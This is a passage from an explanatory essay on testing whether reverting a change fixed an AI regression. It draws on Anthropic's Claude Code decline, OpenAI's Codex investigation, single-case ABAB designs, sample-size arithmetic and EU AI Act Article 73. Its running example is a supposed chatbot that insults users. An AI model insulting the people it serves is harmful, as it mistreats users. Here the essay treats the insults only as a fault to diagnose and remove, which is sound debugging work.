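The caching bug remained for three days after the higher default was restored on April 7. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lower default spoiled 3% of sessions, the caching bug 4% and ordinary mistakes 1%, each independently of the others. A session goes well only if it avoids all three problems, so the share of bad sessions is 1 − 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.99, or about 7.8%. After the revert it is 1 − 0.96 × 0.99, or about 5.0%, a reduction of more than a third. But a programmer who starts 20 sessions a week still has a 64% chance of at least one bad session, compared with 80% before, so most users would still have reason to complain.

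Users also encountered different faults. The caching bug affected a session only after it had been idle for more than an hour. Willison had 11 such sessions open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he prompted more in old sessions than in new ones. Someone who opened a fresh session for every task would never have encountered the bug. For that person, restoring the default could have solved the whole problem, while Willison might have noticed little improvement.

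Anthropic's engineers had trouble seeing the bug. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so they missed it even when they tested the public version. A separate message-queuing experiment, which ran only inside the company, also made the bug harder to reproduce. If an engineer had removed the caching change in a session where the bug was suppressed, nothing would have improved, because the bug was doing no visible harm there. A failed revert shows nothing about the change unless the developer has first seen the failure in the test environment.

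### Users' own reverts

Before Anthropic undid the first change, Claude Code users could undo it themselves by raising the effort setting. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts as bcherny, recommended this on Hacker News in early April to people who wanted the model to think longer. One user replied that he had set the effort to its maximum and had not had a terrible session since. Another wrote that even on high effort, Claude was much more inclined to rush to finish. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quotes a similar complaint from Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who found Claude "extremely sloppy" at maximum effort.

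These reports can all be true if the users had different problems. The caching bug could have discarded Claude's reasoning at any effort level, so raising the effort might help one person and not another. None of these users ran a controlled test, and it isn't known whether the two who still had trouble had left their sessions idle. But their experience was reason enough to doubt that the lower default was the only fault. The default may still have contributed, since Anthropic's tests had found that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results.

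Cherny named two changes that might have reduced how much Claude thought: the lower default and "adaptive thinking", introduced on February 9, which lets the model decide how long to reason. Anthropic's postmortem does not list adaptive thinking as a cause, but it does list the caching bug, which Cherny had not mentioned. If a developer undoes every suspected change and sees no improvement, the cause may still be a change they did not suspect.

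Some of the decline may predate all three of Anthropic's changes. Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. She found that from late February into early March, Claude began reading fewer files before editing code. If the shift began in February, undoing changes made on March 4 or later could not have reversed all of it.

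Cherny objected that Anthropic had started to hide Claude's reasoning from users in February, which probably distorted her estimate of how much Claude reasoned. Hiding the reasoning wouldn't affect a count of the files Claude read, but that count could still have changed because her team was doing different work.

Some complaints would have continued after any revert. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions the theory that users had grown used to what once seemed magical and begun to notice flaws. Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026) quotes a user who doubted Anthropic's announcement that it had resolved all three issues, and who had found the tool "barely usable" for a couple of days. That user may have run into a fourth fault, disliked the new Opus 4.7 or become less tolerant of ordinary mistakes.

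It is also unclear whether Anthropic removed every instruction to be brief when it reverted the word limit. InfoQ reports a Reddit user's claim that some remained in the prompt. This could be consistent with Anthropic's account, because the user quotes the words "short and concise", which do not appear in the line Anthropic says it removed. The user wrote a script to counteract five bad habits, including skipping checks and failing to reread source material. InfoQ treats the script's success as validating Anthropic's diagnosis, but that success is weak evidence about the word limit, because a reminder to reread the source could improve Claude's work whether the carelessness came from the prompt or from training.

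### A line that cost 3%

Anthropic had better evidence against the word limit before it deleted the line. Complaints could hardly have identified the line as a cause, because it went live on April 16 together with Opus 4.7. The release notes for that day (Anthropic, 2026) also list a new effort level, a new command for reviewing code and other features. Any difference between Claude Code on April 15 and April 17 could have come from any of these changes.

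Anthropic had tested the prompt line for several weeks before the release and found no harm. During its investigation, it removed individual lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reverted the prompt. The earlier tests were an honest attempt to find problems, but they did not include the kind of task on which the line did harm.

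A 3% drop on one evaluation could be noise, especially if the developer looks at many evaluations and reports the worst. If a harmless line has a 5% chance of producing an apparent drop on each of 20 independent evaluations, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will show a drop. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both did worse on the same evaluation, which is more convincing. If the noise in the two models were independent, the chance of a shared drop on at least one of the 20 evaluations would be only about 5%. Anthropic did not publish the number of evaluations or the size of the random variation, so the strength of its evidence is unknown.

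### A fault that survived the search

OpenAI had faced similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in the autumn of 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation that found no single large cause. The Codex team believed that several smaller problems and shifts in behaviour had combined. Some older hardware performed slightly worse than the rest. In long sessions, Codex summarised the conversation to save space, and its performance fell with each summary. A bug also made it switch languages mid-answer, but this affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

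The team also tested what were in effect reverts, by running evaluations on every version of the command-line program since 0.40 and on the prompt changes of the previous two months. It concluded that the prompt changes had not contributed to a decline. To reduce the number of variables, it removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a feature on or off without a new software release.

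This search missed one fault, according to John Zachary Fitch, the programmer who later reported it. A security measure in version 0.43.0, released on October 1, stopped Codex from passing on a setting that tells other programs where to find shared code. As a result, some of the programs Codex started ran far more slowly. Fitch sent OpenAI a diagnosis and a way to reproduce the problem on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. This is Fitch's own account, but the quick fix supports it.

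OpenAI's October comparison included versions from before and after this fault, but its evaluations probably did not contain tasks that relied on the missing setting. Going back to an older version would have fixed Fitch's problem but made no difference in a test where the problem never arose. If a revert makes no difference in such a test, that shows only that the change was harmless for the tasks tested.

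### Changes that do harm together

Changes can also interact, so the harm one fault does may depend on which others are present. The discussion so far has mostly left this out. Suppose a developer makes two changes, A and B, to the insulting chatbot, and the share of insulting answers is as follows.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 1% | 1% |
| **With A** | 1% | 8% |

Suppose change A instructs a chatbot to match the user's tone, and change B adds a feature that shows it hostile posts from the web. With both in place, 8% of its answers are insulting. Undoing either change brings the rate down to 1%.

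A developer who undoes A can conclude that the extra insults depended on it while B was in place, but not that A would cause insults by itself or that B was harmless. The harm also can't be divided into a share for each change. Undoing either one alone removes all seven extra percentage points, so the two shares would add up to 200%.

The developer would also be wrong to treat B as safe. The chatbot insults few people with B alone, but a later change that encourages it to copy a user's tone could bring the problem back.

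Anthropic's misrouted requests followed this pattern closely. The routing bug alone misdirected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After the load-balancing change, that share reached 16% in the worst hour. The change would presumably have been harmless with correct routing. Undoing it would have removed about 95% of the misrouting in that hour, and an engineer might then have blamed the change and left the bug in place. Anthropic instead corrected the routing logic, which made the load-balancing change safe to keep.

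Anthropic similarly described the word limit as harmful "in combination with other prompt changes". If so, the 3% drop measures the line's effect alongside those changes. Reverting one of those changes instead might have worked just as well, and the line might do no harm in a different prompt. Anthropic did not say which changes it meant or publish results for each combination.

### When either change is enough

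In other cases, each change can cause the whole problem alone.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 1% | 8% |
| **With A** | 8% | 8% |

Here A and B might be two instructions that each tell the chatbot to be rude. Undoing either one leaves the rate at 8%, because the other is enough to keep it there. A developer who reverts A, restores it and then reverts B will see both reverts fail, and may conclude that neither change had anything to do with the insults. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a standard problem for theories that define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened.

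The order of the reverts can also mislead. If the developer undoes A, leaves it undone, and then undoes B, the insults stop after the second step, so B looks like the cause and A looks harmless. Had the developer undone B first, A would have looked like the cause. In either case, restoring the change that looks harmless will bring the insults back.

One calculation distinguishes the two patterns. Let r be the rate of insults in each configuration, and compute

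interaction = r(both) − r(A alone) − r(B alone) + r(neither).

In the first table this is 8 − 1 − 1 + 1, or +7 percentage points, and in the second it is 8 − 8 − 8 + 1, or −7. It is zero if the effects of the two changes add. For example, the rates might be 1% with neither change, 4% with A alone, 5% with B alone and 8% with both. Undoing either change would then lower the rate, but not to the 1% baseline, which is roughly what happened in the earlier example of the spoiled coding sessions.

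| What the developer undoes | Harm only together | Either is enough | Effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| A | 1% | 8% | 5% |
| B | 1% | 8% | 4% |
| A and B | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The last row is the same in all three cases, so a developer who undoes everything at once, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, can't tell from the result which pattern was present. A developer who undoes only A learns more but still can't fill in the whole table. If the rate falls to 1%, B may have no effect, or it may contribute to the misbehaviour only in combination with A. If the rate stays at 8%, A may be harmless, or A and B may each be enough to cause the misbehaviour. The developer can distinguish these possibilities only by observing the model with A but without B.

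In Anthropic's sampling code, the rounding mismatch and the bug in approximate top-k could each make the most likely token disappear. If the engineers had removed the workaround and then fixed only the mismatch, tokens would still have sometimes gone missing, and the engineers might have wrongly concluded that rounding was not a cause.

A failed revert is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. With the invented probabilities used earlier, it lowered the chance that a change was responsible from 50% to 10%, but that assumed there was no second cause. Suppose instead that if A can produce the insults alone, there is a 50% chance that something else in the system can too. Undoing a harmful A would then stop the insults 45% of the time instead of 90%, so the revert would fail 55% of the time. If A is harmless, the revert still fails 90% of the time. A failure now lowers the chance that A is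 harmful only from 50% to about 38%.

If the test was sound and any lasting effects of the change, such as saved notes or retrained weights, are gone too, the developer can still firmly conclude that the insults did not depend on A with the rest of the system unchanged. That is a good reason to look for another cause, but not a reason to put A back.

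## How can a fix be turned into a proper test?

A developer can safely put a suspected change back in a private copy of the system. A public fix has to work quickly, so it often comes with restarts, announcements and other repairs that could explain the improvement. In a private copy, the developer can make one change at a time, ask the system the same questions each time and repeat the comparison as often as needed.

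### Replaying the failure

The work starts before the fix, because the fix may destroy evidence. The developer of the insulting chatbot should save the failing configuration, including the weights, the filters, the settings and the complete system prompt that the software sent to the model. They should also save the conversations that went wrong, together with whatever else the chatbot was reading, such as search results and its notes about the user. Once the public service is safe, the test has four steps:

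1. Replay the saved prompts on the failing version. If the insults don't return, the copy lacks something that the public system had, and later comparisons will show nothing.
2. Replay the same prompts on the old version. The insults should become rarer.
3. Put the suspected change, and nothing else, back into the old version. The insults should return.
4. Remove the change again. The insults should go away again.

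The first step is necessary even though the developer already has transcripts of the failing version, because the developer collected those transcripts for their insults. Suppose the chatbot insults people at random in 4% of its replies. If the developer replays the prompts behind 100 insulting replies on the same version, only about four of the new replies should be insulting. A developer who replayed them only on the old version and saw four insults might conclude that the revert had removed 96% of the problem, when it had done nothing. This is regression toward the mean, which Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues discuss in *Single-Case Designs Technical Documentation* (2010), their standards for experiments on individual people. People selected for extreme scores tend to score less extremely the next time, whether or not a treatment helps them.

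Long conversations are harder to replay, because the user's later messages were responses to what the chatbot had said. The developer can leave the saved conversation unchanged up to the reply that went wrong and regenerate only that reply. This shows whether the change affects that reply, but not whether the conversation would have reached that point without the change. To find that out, the developer needs a program that plays the user from the beginning.

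### Why repeat the switch?

The procedure follows a design that psychologists and special-education researchers use to study one person at a time. In an ABAB design, also called a withdrawal design, A is a period without a treatment and B is a period with it. *Using Single-Case Designs to Build Evidence* (US HHS Office of Population Affairs, 2023) gives the example of a treatment meant to increase appropriate speech. Researchers count instances of such speech for five days in each period. All the counts are below 40 at first, above 60 with the treatment, below 45 after they withdraw it, and above 60 when they bring it back.

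In an incident, A is the system without the suspected change and B is the system with it. The insulting chatbot's public history was therefore only ABA. Kratochwill and colleagues, who wrote standards for the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews education research, list ABA among the designs that do not meet them. The standards require at least three attempts to show an effect, at three different times. Introducing the change and publicly reverting it provide two, and reinstating it provides the third.

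Repetition helps because an outside event would have to coincide with every switch. With the invented probabilities used earlier, one successful revert favoured the suspected change by 9 to 1. Three independent successes would favour it by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. The successes are not independent, however, if the developer also restarts the servers each time they remove the line. The What Works Clearinghouse (2022) gives a classroom example of this error, in which one teacher teaches all the lessons without a treatment and another teaches all the lessons with it.

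Requiring three demonstrations is a convention, and Kratochwill and colleagues acknowledge that it has no formal basis. They also ask for at least five measurements in each period, or three for a lower rating, and the Clearinghouse's 2022 handbook raised the minimum for the first period to six. A single reply is too crude a measurement because it is either insulting or not, but the percentage of insulting replies in a batch will do.

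Software also allows a better comparison than ABAB. Researchers cannot copy a person, so they have to compare the same person at different times. A developer can copy the model and run the versions with and without the change at once, sending them the same prompts in random order so that nothing outside the test affects only one version. Switching the change on and off still helps check that the first result did not come from a mistake in setting up the copies.

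The design suits only effects that end when their cause does. A pupil who has learned to read new words, for example, does not forget them when the lessons stop. A chatbot's notes can also carry effects from one period into the next, so the developer should restore the same notes before each period. When an effect lasts, researchers often start the treatment at different times for at least three people and check whether each person changes when their own treatment starts. A developer could release a harmless change to three groups of users on three different days and look for the same pattern.

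Reinstatement is meant to bring the behaviour back, so it should be done offline, on a private copy, when the behaviour could hurt someone. Behavioural researchers face this problem too, and Kratochwill and colleagues suggest that one or two measurements might be enough in a period of extreme self-injury. A chatbot's developer seldom needs to limit measurements in this way, because only the people who grade the private copy's replies will see them. If the system can also send emails or run programs, the developer should connect the copy to simulated tools.

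### How many replies are enough?

If a chatbot misbehaved only rarely before a fix, one good answer afterwards is weak evidence that the fix worked, though people often rely on it. Suppose that 4% of replies were insulting before the fix. The next reply has a 96% chance of being polite if the fix did nothing, and a 100% chance if it was a complete cure. One polite reply therefore favours a cure by only 1.04 to 1, which raises its probability from 50% to 51%. It would take 54 polite replies in a row to favour a cure by 9 to 1. A single insulting reply would rule out a complete cure, although the rate of insults may still have fallen.

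To find out whether the rate fell, the developer has to compare two percentages. Suppose the true rates are 4% with the change and 1% without it. A common standard is to accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and to require an 80% chance, known as the power of the test, of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of replies needed from each version is then roughly

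n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0099) / 0.0009 ≈ 421.

A slightly more exact formula gives 424 replies per version, so about 425 is a reasonable target. With that many, the developer should expect about 17 insults from one version and four from the other.

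Detecting smaller differences or rarer failures takes many more replies. Telling a 4% failure rate from a 2% rate takes about 1,140 replies per version. If the chatbot insults one user in 500 and the revert reduces this to one in 2,000, the developer needs about 8,700 replies per version.

These figures assume independent replies. A developer who asks the same question 425 times learns a lot about that question but little about any other. If they instead take several replies to each of many prompts, a standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per prompt and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. With five replies per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the developer needs 1.8 times as many replies, or 765 per version.

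The people who grade the replies should not know which version wrote them. The What Works Clearinghouse requires a second person to score at least 20% of behavioural observations. The two scorers must agree at least 80% of the time or reach 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. The 80% rule is too lenient for rare failures. If 4% of replies are insulting, someone who marks every reply as polite will agree with a perfect grader 96% of the time, but kappa will be zero.

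### Splitting a bundle

If the suspected change is a release with eight parts, reinstating all of it shows only that at least one part matters. Each part can be present or absent, so testing every combination would take 2⁸ = 256 configurations. Zeller's method, which found the reworded line in GDB, is much faster because it repeatedly splits the changes in half to narrow the search.

Suppose change 7 alone causes the insults. The developer adds changes 1 to 4 to the baseline and sees no increase, then tries changes 5 to 8 and sees one. Changes 5 and 6 together produce no increase, but 7 and 8 do. In the fifth and final test, change 7 alone still produces the increase. Testing the second half even after the first half has passed shows the developer whether the failure needs changes from both halves.

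Now suppose the insults appear only when changes 3 and 6 are both present. Neither half fails alone, so the developer searches each half while keeping all of the other half in place.

| Test | Changes added to the baseline | More insults? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | This half is not enough |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | No | The failure needs changes from both halves |
| 3 | 1, 2 and all of 5–8 | No | The failure needs 3, 4 or both |
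| 4 | 3, 4 and all of 5–8 | Yes | 1 and 2 are unnecessary |
| 5 | 3 and all of 5–8 | Yes | 3 is part of the cause |
| 6 | All of 1–4 and 5, 6 | Yes | 7 and 8 are unnecessary |
| 7 | All of 1–4 and 5 | No | 6 is the other part |

The search takes seven tests. Even if the failure needed all eight changes, Zeller's method would find them in 14.

The method is fast because it assumes that adding a change never cures a failure that another change caused, that every combination runs, and that only one set of changes is responsible. If two changes can each cause the insults alone, the search finds only one of them. Zeller's remedy is to undo that change and search again. Testing every combination avoids these assumptions and shows how the changes interact. This is worthwhile for two or three prompt lines, which give four or eight configurations, but rarely for more.

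Each test is also less certain with a chatbot than it was for Zeller. The search for change 7 includes three tests in which the developer must detect an increase in insults. With 425 replies per configuration, each of these tests has 80% power, so the chance of detecting all three increases is only 0.8³, or about 51%. About 1,300 replies per configuration would raise the power to 99% and lower the risk of a false alarm to 1%, so all five tests would probably be correct. The five configurations would then take about 6,500 replies, plus 1,300 from the baseline. Testing all 256 configurations would take more than 100,000 replies, even with only 425 for each.

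If the developer has saved a series of versions, they can use binary search to find the one in which the fault first appeared. The Debugging Book, an online textbook, demonstrates this on eight versions of a small program. Version 1 works and version 8 fails, so the search checks version 4, then 3, then 2, where the fault began. This method needs an old version that worked, which Microsoft did not have for Bing.

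### When each test needs a new model

Prompt lines are easy to test because the developer can edit them without retraining the model. Testing a reward signal or a set of training examples may require a new training run each time, and even one run per test may not be enough, because two runs of the same recipe can produce models that behave differently. If the developer trains one model with the reward and one without, comparing 425 replies from each will show whether those two models differ, but not whether the reward or chance caused the difference. Several smaller training runs may tell the developer more than one large one.

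Developers can narrow the search before retraining. Many save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, at intervals during training. With 64 checkpoints, they need about six tests to find the one where a behaviour first became common, and can then look at what they added to training just before it. This works less well if the behaviour grew gradually or if the suspected reward was present from the start. In its 2026 goblin investigation, OpenAI followed the behaviour through training, but it also needed its audit of the reward to identify a suspected cause.

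Comparing the internals of two models can also suggest where to look for the cause, as it did when Wang and colleagues found the "toxic persona" in 2025. But if several kinds of training data can produce the same internal change, the developer still has to retrain the model to find out which was responsible.

### Testing what lies behind a mitigation

A mitigation can stay in place in public while the developer removes it from a private copy. Suppose the chatbot still has both the suspected prompt line and the filter that blocks insults. With invented figures, the four possible configurations might give these rates:

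| | With the suspected line | Without the suspected line |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter on** | 0% | 0% |
| **Filter off** | 4% | 1% |

Deleting the line seems to make no difference while the filter is on, so the developer should turn the filter off and replay the saved prompts. If the insults return, the developer has reproduced the failure and can delete the line with the filter still off. A fall in the insult rate from 4% to 1% would be good evidence that the line contributes to the insults. If the rate stayed at 4%, the insults would not depend on the line, even if the filter had worked well in public.

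The insults may also fail to return when the filter is removed, perhaps because some later change removed the fault or because the saved prompts no longer provoke it. The developer should then try the prompts on the original failing version before deciding that the filter is unnecessary. If the developer has added several mitigations, it should remove them all at first, because any one of them could hide the fault. If one of them was further training that taught the model to refuse, the developer can't switch it off and has to load the weights from before that training.

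### Records, and a rule in the EU

These tests all require records. The developer should note when each change and mitigation took effect, which versions ran at the same time, and what the chatbot could read. The developer should also decide how to grade replies before seeing the results, and keep a list of every test, including those that found nothing. Publishing the number of failures and the total number of replies for each version would let outsiders judge how strong the evidence is.

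The EU's AI Act legally requires some developers to preserve evidence. Article 73(6) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to investigate a serious incident after reporting it. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes". High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and systems for certain listed uses, such as the administration of justice. The rule probably doesn't cover most ordinary chatbot conversations.

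The article does not say whether an emergency rollback counts as such an investigation. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance prohibits such alterations "during the investigation" unless the provider informs the authorities. That prohibition could also cover a rollback. A provider would be prudent to notify the authorities before rolling back if it can do so without prolonging the harm. Tests on a private copy seem less likely to break the rule, because they leave the deployed system unchanged.

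Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect that July, postponed the high-risk rules in chapter III of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in chapter IX, and another law firm, Steptoe, notes that the Omnibus did not change the dates of duties it did not specifically address. But chapter III also contains the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Those rules apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for regulated products, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Article 73 may therefore have little practical effect before December 2027.

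### What to write in an incident report

A company has to describe the cause to users long before it finishes this work, and it can do so honestly at any stage. Its report on the insulting chatbot might read as follows.

| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| A mitigation worked | "On Wednesday we added a filter that blocks insulting replies. We do not yet know what caused them. We suspect a prompt line that we added on Monday, but we have not tested it." |
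| A public revert worked | "The insults began after we added a prompt line on Monday and stopped after we deleted it on Wednesday. The line probably contributed. We also restarted our servers on Wednesday, and we have not yet put the line back in a test." |
| Offline reinstatement worked | "We replayed 425 saved prompts on a private copy. We counted 17 insulting replies with the line and 4 without it. When we put the line back, the count rose to 19, and when we removed it again, it fell to 5. The line made insults more common in the system we were running that week. We do not know why the model responds to it this way, or whether other instructions could have the same effect." |

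If the company reverted a whole release, it should name the release, rather than a single line, as the probable contributor. If the offline replay failed to reproduce the insults, the second wording would still be accurate, but the company should also report that result.
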